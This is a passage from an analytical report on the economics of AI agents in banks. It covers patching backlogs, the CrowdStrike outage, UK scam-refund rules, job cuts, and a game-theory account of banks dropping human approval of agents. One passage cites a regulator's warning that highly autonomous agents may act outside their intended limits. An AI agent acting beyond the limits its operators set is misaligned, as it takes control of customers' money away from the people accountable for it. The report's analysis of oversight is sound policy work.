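Firms probably did about the same amount of repair work in both years, even though the percentage of flaws they fixed fell. The typical firm had 50% more of these flaws to fix than the year before. If it fixed 38 of 100 flaws in the earlier year, it fixed 39 of 150 in the later one. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that repair capacity stayed about the same while the workload grew. Verizon's researchers blamed this inability to keep up more than attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), though they expected new models to make the problem worse.

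Faster patching can't close the whole gap. Kutscher reports that attackers now exploit flaws an average of seven days before a patch exists. Adding Verizon's 43 days to install the patch leaves a firm exposed for about 50 days. A firm that installed the patch within three days would still be exposed for ten. The two numbers come from different samples, and many flaws are never exploited, but for the dangerous ones a bank needs protection that works before it has a patch. It can disconnect the vulnerable service, restrict who can reach it, or contain an intruder who gets through.

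### What AI finders and patchers achieve

The clearest public test of automatic repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. DARPA had planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source software. Together, the systems found 54 of them and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task.

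These results are impressive, but the conditions were easier than a bank's. The organisers could test whether a patch removed the flaw and left the program working, but not whether the patched program would still work with a 30-year-old accounts system whose developers have retired.

Some banks have now given Mythos a more realistic trial. Anthropic first offered the model through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access for defensive work. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase was a launch partner and that several other large US banks also have access. According to its sources, the model has found hundreds to thousands of flaws of low to moderate severity. It is also good at combining minor flaws into a serious one, so banks can no longer put off fixing the minor ones with much confidence.

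Banks have responded by installing some patches in days instead of weeks. Two of the sources said banks may have to take systems offline more often as a result. Cost is an obstacle for smaller banks, because the model costs five times as much per unit of text as Anthropic's next most capable public model did at the time. Large banks have been sharing their findings with smaller ones.

Once a bank knows about its vulnerabilities, it is often limited mainly by how many changes it can safely make. Staff have to test each patch with the other programs that depend on the patched software, agree on a time when customers will tolerate an interruption, and prepare a way to undo the change. In the opinion article *Why Mythos could destroy Britain's banking industry*, Abrol says a bank may need months to identify, approve, test and deploy a fix, while an attacker with AI may need hours to find the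 weak point.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 fixes to make and can test and release 50 changes a week. At one fix per change, it needs 20 weeks. Using an AI system to write each patch in 45 minutes instead of two days doesn't shorten this, because testing and release are the bottleneck. Bundling ten fixes into each release would cut the time to two weeks. But if 1% of the fixes cause a fault, about one release in ten will contain at least one faulty fix, and the bank will have to withdraw the working fixes in that release too.

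AI could help more with the slow steps by writing tests, tracing which programs depend on one another, and suggesting which minor flaw to fix first because it appears in the most combinations. It doesn't need permission to install patches to do any of this. A manager who has to sign off 500 changes a week may approve them as a formality, as can happen with alert closures.

### The CrowdStrike outage

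On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike itself showed what can go wrong when a company changes live systems quickly everywhere. It sent an update to its Falcon security software on Windows computers. The update was a small file of instructions for recognising a technique attackers had begun to use, not a new version of the program. CrowdStrike sent out such files quickly so that customers would be protected as early as possible.

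This file made computers crash. According to the company's root cause analysis, published that August, its new instructions referred to 21 pieces of information, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing one, it tried to read memory it should not have. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's automatic checks passed the file because the software that examined it also had an error. Earlier files of the same type had worked, which gave CrowdStrike confidence in the process, but none of them had needed the 21st item, so they had never tested the faulty part.

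The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems. The insurance company Parametrix used a model to estimate the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, of which banks lost about $1.15 billion.

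Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed, which made the update harder to reverse than it had looked. Many of them could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to restart them in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

A staged release would have prevented most of the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other customers would have waited an extra hour for protection against one technique. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind, but it did not take the same precautions with these smaller files.

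After the crash, CrowdStrike began releasing these updates in stages too, gave customers more control over when to accept them, and added checks for the mismatch that caused it. Microsoft now requires companies in its programme for Windows security software to roll out updates gradually and monitor the results.

The CrowdStrike outage is the best evidence against letting AI systems install their own patches everywhere at once, even though no AI system caused it and a human reviewer might well have missed the 21st item. A bank that allowed this would rely on automatic checks, as CrowdStrike did, and many of its patches would affect programs that the checks had never covered.

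The outage is a weaker argument against automatic containment. CrowdStrike's mistake was changing the software on every machine at once, whereas containment software can act within seconds on rules that its maker has spent weeks testing. Microsoft follows this approach by running new detectors in audit mode and releasing them gradually.

### Machine-speed defence and its alternatives

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike calls the situation an "AI arms race" and says security teams must operate faster than their adversaries. He is right about the first response to a likely intrusion on a laptop, because the attacker may need only minutes, isolating the laptop takes seconds, and an analyst can undo it the same morning.

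Comparing a bank's patching speed with an attacker's speed is misleading, because an attacker can fail 99 times in a hundred and still break in, while one mistake in a hundred patches may stop a bank's payments. A bank should patch in less than 43 days, and its exposure to known attacks is a good reason to spend money on testing, but that doesn't mean software should approve its own changes. A reasonable compromise would let software install patches without approval on a small group of unimportant machines, watch for faults, and ask a person before installing them more widely.

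Even when attacks are fast, a bank may do better to spend its money on basic precautions than on faster reaction. Sophos (2026) found that multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, was missing where it mattered in 59% of 661 cases. Most victims had it somewhere, but not on the account or system that the attacker used. ReliaQuest's *Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) traced most of the company's customers' incidents in 2025 to the same basic gaps, five of which the company had named the year before. Both companies sell rapid response, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the value of basic precautions.

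Prevention can also give people more time to respond. Segmentation divides a network into parts, so that a clerk's laptop can't connect directly to the payment servers. CrowdStrike acknowledged in 2019 that breakout time depends on the defender as well as the attacker, and that intruders move faster through poorly protected networks. If segmentation doubled the average breakout time from 29 minutes to 58, a team with a 60-minute queue would contain 36% of attacks in time instead of 13%, under the same assumptions as before. Segmentation would also reduce the damage from attacks that the team missed.

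Segmentation has drawbacks too. Staff may lose connections they need, and a bank with old systems may not know which programs exchange data. Kutscher recommends at least separating backups from the main account directory, because ransomware groups now try to destroy backups. A bank that can restore its systems from backups loses less if an attack is contained too late, and has less reason to let software shut down an important server on its own.

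## Who pays for missed fraud and for wrong blocks

How much a bank will do to prevent a loss depends on how much of it the bank must bear, and for fraud the law largely determines that share. If a thief pays with a stolen card or password, UK law protects the customer. Neopay (2025), citing the banks' trade body UK Finance, reports that more than 98% of these victims get a full refund. Refunds for authorised payment scams, in which victims send the money themselves, used to depend on the victim's bank.

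### One scam under three liability rules

In the earlier example, a missed scam costs £500 and a wrong block costs the bank £20. The table shows how the sending bank's best policy changes with its share of the £500. The last column assumes the bank has analysts who make no mistakes and cost the same as before.

| Sending bank's share of the loss | Without analysts, it blocks above | With analysts, it starts reviewing at |
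|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| Half | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| All | 3.8% | 1.6% |

A bank that bears none of the loss saves no money by stopping a scam, even when it is certain the payment is fraudulent. As its share of the loss grows, it has more reason both to block payments automatically and to pay people to check them. Liability makes banks intervene more often, but it doesn't by itself favour software over staff. Banks turn to software because they would soon run out of analysts if they tried to check many more payments by hand.

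Splitting the loss between two banks can leave neither with a reason to block a payment, even when blocking it would save them money overall. Suppose a payment has a 5% chance of being a scam. Letting it through costs the two banks £25 on average, and blocking it costs £19. But each bank expects to lose only £12.50, so neither has a reason to pay the £19. A split does give the receiving bank a reason to act, though, and that bank can see whether the account is a week old and is emptied after every deposit, which the sending bank usually can't.

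### The UK reimbursement rule

Since October 2024, UK banks have normally had to refund victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the customer orders the transfer, within five business days. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. This description comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned to assess its own policies.

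The bank may deduct up to £100 and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000. It can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning, unless she was too vulnerable to protect herself. The rule doesn't cover transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, or civil disputes, such as an argument with a builder about bad work.

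Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, and most other firms refunded 17%. Receiving banks generally paid nothing. Putting those shares into the cost model gives a rough idea of how the rule changed each firm's incentives.

| Firm | Blocks above, in 2023 | Blocks above, under an equal split |
|---|---|---|
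| Sending bank in the voluntary code | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Sending bank outside the code | 19% | 7.4% |
| Receiving bank | Never | 7.4% |

The rule may have slightly weakened the financial reason to stop a scam for sending banks that already refunded most victims, because the receiving bank now pays half. It changed much more for sending banks outside the code and for all receiving banks.

A firm can also reduce its losses by rejecting claims instead of preventing scams. One firm in the evaluation rejected 28% of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough, while most larger firms rejected under 1% for that reason. Five firms dismissed 20% of claims by value as civil disputes, while others dismissed 2% or less. If a bank expects to reject 30% of claims, its expected share of a £500 scam falls from £250 to £175, and it lets through payments that are up to 10.3% likely to be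 scams.

The £85,000 cap affects very few claims. Only 108 exceeded it in the first year, or 0.07% of those that qualified for a refund. But the cap limits the incentive to stop the largest scams, since the sending bank's compulsory share of a £250,000 loss is £42,500, or 17%. Victims of investment fraud, who often lose the most, may also miss the deadline for claims, which is 13 months after the last payment. Refundee, a company that represents victims, told Frontier Economics that its clients took 18 months on average to report investment fraud.

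### How much victims get back

Published refund rates range from 54% to 88%, mostly because they leave out different losses.

| Source and period | Share of losses refunded | Which losses count |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics, before the rule | 54% | Confirmed scams by UK bank transfer |
| Frontier Economics, January to September 2025 | 65% | The same |
| PSR, October 2024 to March 2026 | 88% | Only claims that firms accepted as qualifying |

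The 88% comes from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which also reports that customers made about 438,300 claims in those 18 months and that 301,500 of them qualified. The 88% therefore leaves out nearly a third of claims. It helps show whether firms pay once they accept that they must, but the 65% is a better measure of what happens to victims in general.

The regulator sees no sign that customers have become careless because they expect a refund, and notes that firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. The low rate is weak evidence, because firms find the standard hard to apply. One told researchers that it had rejected no claims on this ground because the bar was so high. Low awareness of the rule is a better reason to doubt that customers have become careless, since only 24% knew in January 2025 that it existed.

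### Did the rule reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics estimates that scam losses on Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, were £73 million (21%) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116, so the drop wasn't due to people transferring less money.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The best evidence that it worked is that fraud fell most where the incentives changed most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size reduced that ratio by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, no firm reduced it by more than 23%, and some did not reduce it at all.

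Part of this pattern would probably have appeared anyway. A firm with an unusually bad 2023 was likely to improve, and some firms outside the voluntary code had weak controls that they would have had to fix eventually. Outgoing fraud also fell at eight of the 11 code members in the study, although under the cost model they had no new reason to block outgoing payments. Either they had other motives, such as keeping customers' trust, or receiving banks had closed so many scammers' accounts that fewer scams succeeded anywhere.

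The interviews suggest the rule had a real effect. One firm outside the code said its chief executive had led a review of its controls because of the new liability. It then added machine-learning models, a system for holding and releasing risky payments, and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule was a key driver of the fall but says it can't be definitive about how much it contributed. The Payment Systems Regulator was less careful, attributing the whole reduction to the policy in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*.

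Some scammers seem to have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. After several stable years, customers' losses on scam transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That £39 million increase would offset more than half of the £73 million if the rule caused all of it.

Authorised scam losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million, up 22% on a year earlier, and cases rose 25%, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses as fraud ‘remains one of biggest threats’* (2026). These figures come from UK Finance and include scams outside the rule, as The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026) notes. Some of the losses are from scams that happened long before 2026, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the money leaves.

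That delay can't easily explain the whole rise. Investment scams, which take longest to discover, account for only about half of it. Most of the rest comes from payments for goods that never arrived and advance fees for services that didn't exist, and victims of these scams usually find out much sooner. The improvement Frontier Economics measured up to September 2025 may have partly reversed since.

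UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that reimbursement helps victims but isn't stopping the fraud. The trade body wants online platforms and telecoms companies to pay towards prevention. Its members would benefit if they did, but it still has a point. In the first half of 2026, 58% of scams began online and 16% began with a call or text. A platform that bears none of the loss has no direct financial reason to remove a fake advert, which puts it in the same position as the bank in the top row of the first table.

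### What banks did about their liability

The PSR's policies led firms to spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year, mostly on detecting and preventing fraud. Most commonly, firms improved their in-house monitoring and bought tools from outside suppliers. Some firms stopped questioning every payment above a set value and began choosing which payments to question by type of scam and customer, which requires a model.

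Firms also hired people, and told Frontier Economics that in the riskiest cases specialist staff often had to talk to customers directly to break the scammer's influence over them. The hiring fits the cost model, in which a bank that bears more of the loss starts reviewing at a lower score.

Prevention matters because firms rarely get the money back. Sending firms recovered 16% of the value of qualifying claims. A receiving bank that waits for a complaint before freezing an account will usually find it empty, so the bank has a strong reason to let software freeze the money as it arrives.

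### Money laundering and closed accounts

Banks that look for money laundering face a similar choice, but they risk a penalty for a missed case rather than having to pay a refund. An unnecessary report takes only staff time, and the customer usually doesn't know the bank has filed one. This leads to defensive reporting, where a bank reports a customer mainly to protect itself from blame.

Suppose that failing to report a launderer costs a bank $10,000 on average, including cases that nobody ever discovers. The US Treasury estimates that a report takes two hours, which costs about $100 at $50 an hour. The bank would then save money on average by reporting any customer with more than a 1% chance of being a launderer, even though 99 out of 100 customers at that threshold are innocent. The banks' estimate of 21 hours per report, which is probably too high, would raise the threshold to about 11%.

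AI agents that draft reports could therefore increase the number of useless ones. If an agent cut the bank's cost per report to $10, the limit in the example would fall to 0.1%, and investigators at the authorities would have more reports to read.

Closing an account does much more harm to an innocent customer than reporting her. The UK scam rule has made closure more attractive, because a receiving bank now pays half the loss when a scammer uses one of its accounts. Suppose a bank earns £40 a year from an account and would lose £2,500 if it belonged to a money mule. If the bank could only keep or close accounts, it would close any with more than a 1.6% chance of being a mule's. Among accounts right at that threshold, about 60 honest customers would lose theirs for every mule. Holding a suspicious deposit for a day would prevent much of the same loss and do honest customers far less harm.

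Firms told Frontier Economics that they had frozen and closed more suspected mule accounts and tightened checks on new customers. To illustrate how much harm a freeze can do, a consumer organisation described a scam victim with very limited mobility who relied on online banking. Frontier Economics judges that honest customers face a limited risk of losing access to banking, but it relies partly on several large firms saying they expected no serious effect, and it has no count of wrongly closed accounts. One bank said it does not automate its decisions to close customers' accounts. That is a sensible limit on autonomy, since a customer may need weeks to replace a bank account but only minutes to repeat a blocked payment.

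### Who bears the cost of a wrong block

A bank knows exactly how much it has refunded, but it may never learn what a wrong block cost the customer. Frontier Economics could not estimate that cost for the whole market because firms did not provide comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Other firms worried about business customers, for whom a delay can mean unpaid wages or a lost property purchase.

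Counting delays to honest customers could turn the rule's estimated net benefit into a loss. Frontier Economics subtracts firms' extra costs from the £73 million fall in fraud and finds a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year, but it subtracts nothing for these delays. In 2023, the PSR had expected friction and delays to cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that gives a result between a loss of £8 million and a gain of £23 million. Frontier Economics believes the true benefit is higher, because scams would probably have grown without the rule.

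In the cost model, a bank makes the best choice for everyone when its share of the loss from missed fraud equals its share of the cost of wrong blocks. If its share of the loss is larger, it blocks too much. Suppose a wrong block costs the bank £20 and the customer another £20. Counting everyone's costs, a £500 payment is worth blocking only if the probability of fraud is above 40/540, or 7.4%. A bank that bears the whole loss from fraud blocks above 3.8%, which is too cautious. If it bears half the loss, the same as its share of the cost of wrong blocks, it blocks above 7.4%.

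If the payment is somebody's wages and a wrong block costs that person £80, the right threshold is 16.7%, and even a bank that bears half the loss blocks far too readily. But being scammed also hurts people in ways a refund doesn't repair. In a PSR survey, 85% of victims reported lasting effects, such as trusting other people less. If we value that distress at £500, the right threshold in the wages example falls to 9.1%.

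Customers' preferences are an unreliable guide to how readily a bank should block payments. A customer who expects a full refund for fraud has little financial reason to accept any block, while one who expects no refund may welcome several. Some customers complained about the extra checks but changed their minds once they understood why the bank had stepped in.

### What wrong blocks cost the bank

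Banks bear some of the cost of wrong blocks. They lose fees and customers, have to answer complaints, and in the UK owe interest and charges on transfers they delay. Under its Consumer Duty, the FCA also judges firms by the outcomes their customers get. One firm reported that it held more payments after the rule began but later resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones, which is consistent with wrong blocks costing it money.

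These pressures are probably weaker than the pressure to stop fraud. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received relatively few complaints about delays. That could mean the delays did little harm, or that few people bother to complain about a payment that went through a day late. The ombudsman also handles complaints from customers whose bank refused a refund, and some banks say it has ordered them to refund losses from cryptocurrency scams that the rule excludes. Such decisions give banks a reason to block more payments.

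The volume of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the rule's first year, so customers have not abandoned bank transfers. But they couldn't have avoided the new checks by switching banks, because the rule covers nearly all banks.

Some of the cost falls on other businesses. One provider of direct bank payments reports that after a bank began asking customers to use a card reader the first time they paid a shop directly from their account, the share of these payments that customers completed fell by about ten percentage points. The shops lost sales and the provider lost business, while the bank reduced its exposure to fraud. The provider has an interest in the argument, and its figures cover only one year.

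Publishing each bank's rate of wrong blocks would help researchers, but it might not change much. The PSR has published banks' scam and refund figures since 2023, and Frontier Economics found little sign that this changed how banks or customers behaved. Making banks pay for their mistakes has worked better. If a bank owed £20 to every customer it wrongly blocked, a wrong block would cost it £40, and even a bank that bore the whole loss from scams would block only payments with more than a 7.4% chance of being a scam. Customers who triggered a block on purpose would have to be excluded from the payment.

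## Cost cutting, rivalry and vendors

Even a bank that lost no money to fraud would want to spend less on staff. An agent saves staff some time by preparing work for them to approve, and much more by finishing the work alone.

### What an approval step costs

Suppose a bank receives 6,000 address-change requests a week. Each takes a clerk 12 minutes, and each clerk has 30 hours a week for this work, so the bank needs 40 clerks. If an AI agent prepares each update, a clerk still needs seven minutes to open the file and check the change. If the agent is allowed to complete 85% of requests alone, clerks see only the other 15%.

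| Arrangement | Clerks needed |
|---|---|
| No AI | 40 |
| The agent prepares every change and a clerk approves it | 23 |
| The agent completes 85% of changes alone | 6 |
| The same, but the other 15% take twice as long and clerks check a 5% sample | 13 |

The last row is the most realistic, since the requests an agent can't handle are likely to be the awkward ones. At £40,000 a year per clerk, moving from approval to this arrangement saves about another £410,000, or £1.56 for each change the agent makes alone. A thief who redirects a customer's post can intercept a new bank card, so suppose a wrong change costs £1,000 on average. Dropping approval then loses money if it lets through more than one extra wrong change in every 640 of these changes.

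Banks also find it harder to save money with AI that only assists staff. A branch clerk who spends an hour a day on address changes saves 25 minutes with AI help, but the bank still pays her for the whole day. In a large team, the saved time adds up to whole jobs. Barclays executives said in October 2026 that they would need "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive" (Cameron, 2026, *AI is coming for bankers*). So a bank can cut staff without giving software more autonomy.

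### What banks have said about jobs

JPMorgan has given some of the most detailed staffing figures. In May 2025 Marianne Lake, who ran its consumer bank, expected operations headcount to fall by about 10% over five years, according to eFinancialCareers. Business Today (2026) reported the following February that operations staff had fallen by 4% in a year, while jobs dealing with clients or bringing in revenue had risen by 4%. In July, chief executive Jamie Dimon told analysts that AI had cut jobs by 30% to 40% in some parts of the bank, according to The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*.

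JPMorgan's total headcount still rose by 1% over the year, according to *'Agentflation'* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026), a newsletter from Evident, which tracks banks' use of AI. Dimon said the bank had offered most of the affected employees other jobs. In her *Letter to Shareholders*, chief operating officer Piepszak (2026) wrote that "the goal is not fewer headcount" and that the bank would reinvest the freed capacity in growth. A bank that does this may become more productive without its wage bill falling.

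Barclays said in October 2026 that it would cut about 5,000 jobs, or 5% of its workforce, by the end of the year. About 60% of the jobs are in support functions, and KBC's *Barclays cutting 5,000 jobs as it increases reliance on AI* says many will probably be in Indian back offices. The bank forecasts £1.1 billion of gross efficiency savings in 2027, but IBTimes UK's *Barclays CEO Calls AI 'The Icing on the Cake'* (2026) says this includes savings from simpler processes and other reorganisation. The union Unite accused Barclays of using AI as an excuse. Barclays' chief executive said AI was the icing and "not the cake", which partly supports the union because it implies that most of the savings come from elsewhere.

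Standard Chartered plans to cut 15% of its corporate-function roles by 2030, which Reuters put at more than 7,000 jobs (Li, *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs, boost AI*). Chief executive Bill Winters described the plan as replacing "lower-value human capital" in some cases. He later complained that people had taken his words out of context, but he did not withdraw the planned cuts (Morningstar, *Standard Chartered CEO Winters says AI comments taken "out of context"*).

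In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 customer-service jobs. It had announced the cuts after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime. In August the bank apologised and let the employees stay. Forty-five jobs are very few for a bank of that size, but the episode shows how easily a firm can count a saving before the workload has fallen.

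None of these banks has said how many of its cuts depend on agents that act without approval. Of the eight large US banks that had reported by mid-July, four had more staff than a year earlier and four had fewer. The announcements strongly suggest that banks want to spend less on back-office staff, but they are weak evidence that banks are removing people from decisions to achieve this.

### A game between two banks

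A bank may stop requiring human approval for its AI agents' actions because it fears that a rival will do so first. Suppose two banks compete for the same customers and each decides whether to require approval. The table shows one bank's profit in arbitrary units.

| | Rival requires approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Bank requires approval | 3 | 1 |
| Bank drops approval | 4 | 2 |

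The bank earns one more by dropping approval, whatever the rival does. The rival has the same payoffs, so both drop it and earn 2 each, although they would earn 3 each if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The trap exists only under certain assumptions. Dropping approval has to win customers, through lower prices or faster service, before the mistakes drive them away. Once both banks drop approval, neither has a price advantage, but both still pay for the mistakes. If agents made so few mistakes that both banks earned 4 without approval, dropping it would be an improvement. The banks must also be unable to hold each other to a promise to keep approval. The game allows only two choices, but a real bank can drop approval for address changes and keep it for large payments.

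Quick punishment removes the trap. Suppose mistakes cost a bank without approval an extra 1.5 in the same year, through refunds, fines and lost customers. It then earns 2.5 against a careful rival and 0.5 against a careless one, less than the 3 and 1 it would earn by keeping approval. Any penalty above 1 is enough, as long as the bank expects to pay it. A fine of 4 with a one-in-five chance of being imposed is an expected penalty of only 0.8, and a manager who expects to change jobs before the investigation ends may ignore even that.

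Banks also compete with the same rivals every year. If each would copy the other, the first to drop its approval step gains 1 for a year and then loses 1 in every later year. It loses overall unless it values each year's profit at less than half the previous year's. But this deters banks only if they can see what their rivals have done, and outsiders cannot see whether a bank has an approval step.

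Banks can hear their rivals talk about AI agents, but that talk is a poor guide to how much the rivals use them. Mousavizadeh and Ayles compared how often 15 US banks discussed agents on investor calls with the share of the banks' publicly known AI uses that involved agents, and found that the gap had roughly doubled in a year. A board that believes the talk could stop requiring approval in order to catch up with banks that still require it.

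### Is there a race?

Dimon has come closest to describing the game in public. "You don't uniquely benefit from AI," he told analysts, adding that otherwise two decades of computerisation would have given the bank profit margins of 80%. He meant that rivals adopt the same tools and competition passes the savings to customers. Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, disagrees and says AI increasingly sets companies apart. Lake said, according to a transcript published by JPMorganChase, that competitors would become more efficient too, but that her bank had other advantages, such as trust. If customers choose a bank for its trustworthiness, a careless bank has more to lose than it does in the game.

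The game also counts only the banks' profits. Dimon said that "the ultimate beneficiary of AI will be our customers", according to PYMNTS's *Dimon Says AI Will Make Banking Better and Tougher*. If both banks' profits fall from 3 to 2 because they charge less, their customers may be better off, as long as mistakes don't cost customers more than they save.

British banks are racing to adopt agents, though the projects Reuters describes are cautious. Its *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials with retail customers. NatWest was testing agents that investigate complaints, and Lloyds had announced a pilot for its own employees. Lloyds also suggested that software might one day move savings into tax-free accounts if customers agreed beforehand. Starling planned a tool that would set up standing orders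 when a customer asked for a budget.

These banks were also working with the FCA, which said it would hold senior managers responsible for wrongdoing. The FCA was involved before the agents reached customers, unlike in the version of the game where punishment comes late or never. None of the three banks told Reuters that it planned to drop an approval step because a rival had. The Bank of England's 2026 survey doesn't suggest that many firms did so later, since only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

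JPMorgan is a better example of rivalry leading to autonomy. It is developing Smart Cash, an agent that will automatically move customers' money between accounts and investments to earn more. Analysts had warned that an outside company's agent might otherwise move the money out of the bank, though the heads of U.S. Bank and PNC dismissed that threat.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has added to the pressure to adopt AI. In October 2026 it told firms to recognise "the risks of not adopting AI such as reduced competitiveness" and a weaker ability to handle cyber threats, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The warning is about having no AI, and a bank that uses agents and approves their actions has already adopted AI. A manager could still cite the warning to support almost any project.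 The same report says highly autonomous agents may act outside their intended limits, and it calls for boards to oversee them. Adoption and autonomy are harder to separate when containing cyberattacks, because a tool that waits for approval may act too late.

### How suppliers charge

The way suppliers price their agents can make approval look expensive. Software companies have traditionally charged for each employee who uses a product, so they lose revenue if the product lets a customer employ fewer people. Some now charge for each case the software resolves. The customer-service company Intercom, for example, has charged $0.99 for each query its Fin agent resolves.

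In the address example, a clerk's 12 minutes cost the bank £5.13. Suppose a supplier charges £2 for each change its agent completes. If nobody checks the change, the bank saves £3.13. If a clerk spends seven minutes approving it, her time costs £2.99 and the bank saves only 14p. A supplier that earns nothing when its agent hands a case to a person also has a reason to reduce handovers. A bank can limit this by defining "resolved" carefully, for example by refusing to pay for changes that the customer later disputes.

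In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it would bundle Security Copilot, the assistant featured in its study of incident times, into its top business subscription, up to a monthly allowance. A security manager who already has the subscription can try the agents that run on it without asking for money. That is convenient, but it can also remove a check, because a budget request often leads somebody else to ask what the software is allowed to do and who will supervise it.

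### Agents for small banks

Most small banks will not build their own agents. They rent their core system, the software that records accounts and transactions, from a provider such as FIS or Fiserv. Both companies announced agents in May 2026. Renting spreads the cost of development over many banks.

FIS (2026) is building its Financial Crimes AI Agent with Anthropic. When a money-laundering case opens, the agent is supposed to gather the evidence, as in the café example, and put the riskiest cases before investigators. BMO and Amalgamated Bank are the first partners, and FIS planned to offer the agent more widely in the second half of 2026. FIS says investigations will shrink to minutes, from hours according to one sentence of its release and from days according to another.

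FIS's chief executive says every bank "wants AI that acts, not just assists", but Anthropic's head of financial services says in the same release that investigators will still make every decision, so the product only assists. The pitch probably reflects the savings banks hope for, while the design probably reflects what banks think their supervisors will accept. FIS will judge the agent by cost per case, manual work and review time. The release also promises better reports and fewer false positives, but none of the three measures would show whether investigators were missing more launderers.

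Fiserv (2026) launched agentOS, a system on which banks can run agents from Fiserv, other suppliers, or their own staff. Its first four agents include one that triages money-laundering alerts. Fiserv (2026) separately announced that it was working with OpenAI on agents for the tasks that use the most operational capacity. Six institutions were helping to develop agentOS, and two early users were running pilots. One of the two, Boulder Dam Credit Union, said an agent had cut the time for a report from ten minutes to seconds. If staff write that report once every working day, the agent saves them about 42 hours a year.

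Fiserv expected agentOS to be widely available by August and says that human oversight is part of the design. It is less clear that small banks can influence that design. EIN Presswire's *A Catastrophic Gap Has Been Identified* (2026), a press release for a white paper by Stephen Bishop and Tony del Fierro, says that Fiserv has 6,000 financial clients, most of them too small to demand particular terms. Bishop and del Fierro are promoting their own method for controlling agents, so they benefit if readers are alarmed. But a credit union can't easily replace its core system, and although it can decline to switch an agent on, it may accept the supplier's default settings because it has nobody to review them.

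Fiserv also needs something new to sell. Its revenue fell by 1% in the third quarter of 2026, and it wrote down the value of past acquisitions by $6.45 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *FISV Stock Surges After Earnings Beat* (2026).

### Weak returns

Most firms cannot yet point to higher profits from AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 1,719 people across many industries by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of all respondents said AI had added anything to their firm's operating profit, about the same share as before.

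These two figures describe different groups. Among smaller firms, the share scaling up agents stayed at 22%. The overall share, weighted by the number of answers from each group, rose only from about 24% to 29%. Even if every newly scaling firm had begun to profit from AI that year, the 37% would have risen by only five points. Profits may also take longer than a year to appear. The flat 37% is therefore poor evidence that agents don't raise profits. It does suggest they hadn't transformed many firms' profits by mid-2026, and the share reporting gains of at least 5% of operating profit also stayed at about 6%.

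Results in finance look similar. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 40% of respondents reported higher profitability from AI and 43% reported no change, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026). Among large institutions, 76% found the value of AI hard to measure. Dimon said in October 2025 that JPMorgan spent about $2 billion a year on AI and got about $2 billion in benefits, according to Fortune (2025).

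Job cuts have also lagged behind forecasts. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 14% of respondents at firms using AI said it had reduced their workforce, while 32% had expected a reduction the year before. Now 39% expect one in the coming year.

Disappointing returns could slow the spread of autonomy, because firms may cancel projects before anyone trusts the agents enough to let them act. The research firm Gartner predicted that companies would abandon more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear value, Reuters reported. Running costs already limit the use of AI at 24% of the financial institutions in McKinsey's survey.

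But weak returns can also strengthen the case for dropping human approval. Suppose the address-change agent costs £600,000 a year. With approval, it saves £667,000 in wages, a net saving of £67,000. Without approval, it saves about £1.08 million, a net saving of about £480,000. A finance director who sees the first result might cancel the project or ask why the bank still pays 23 people to check work that is nearly always right.

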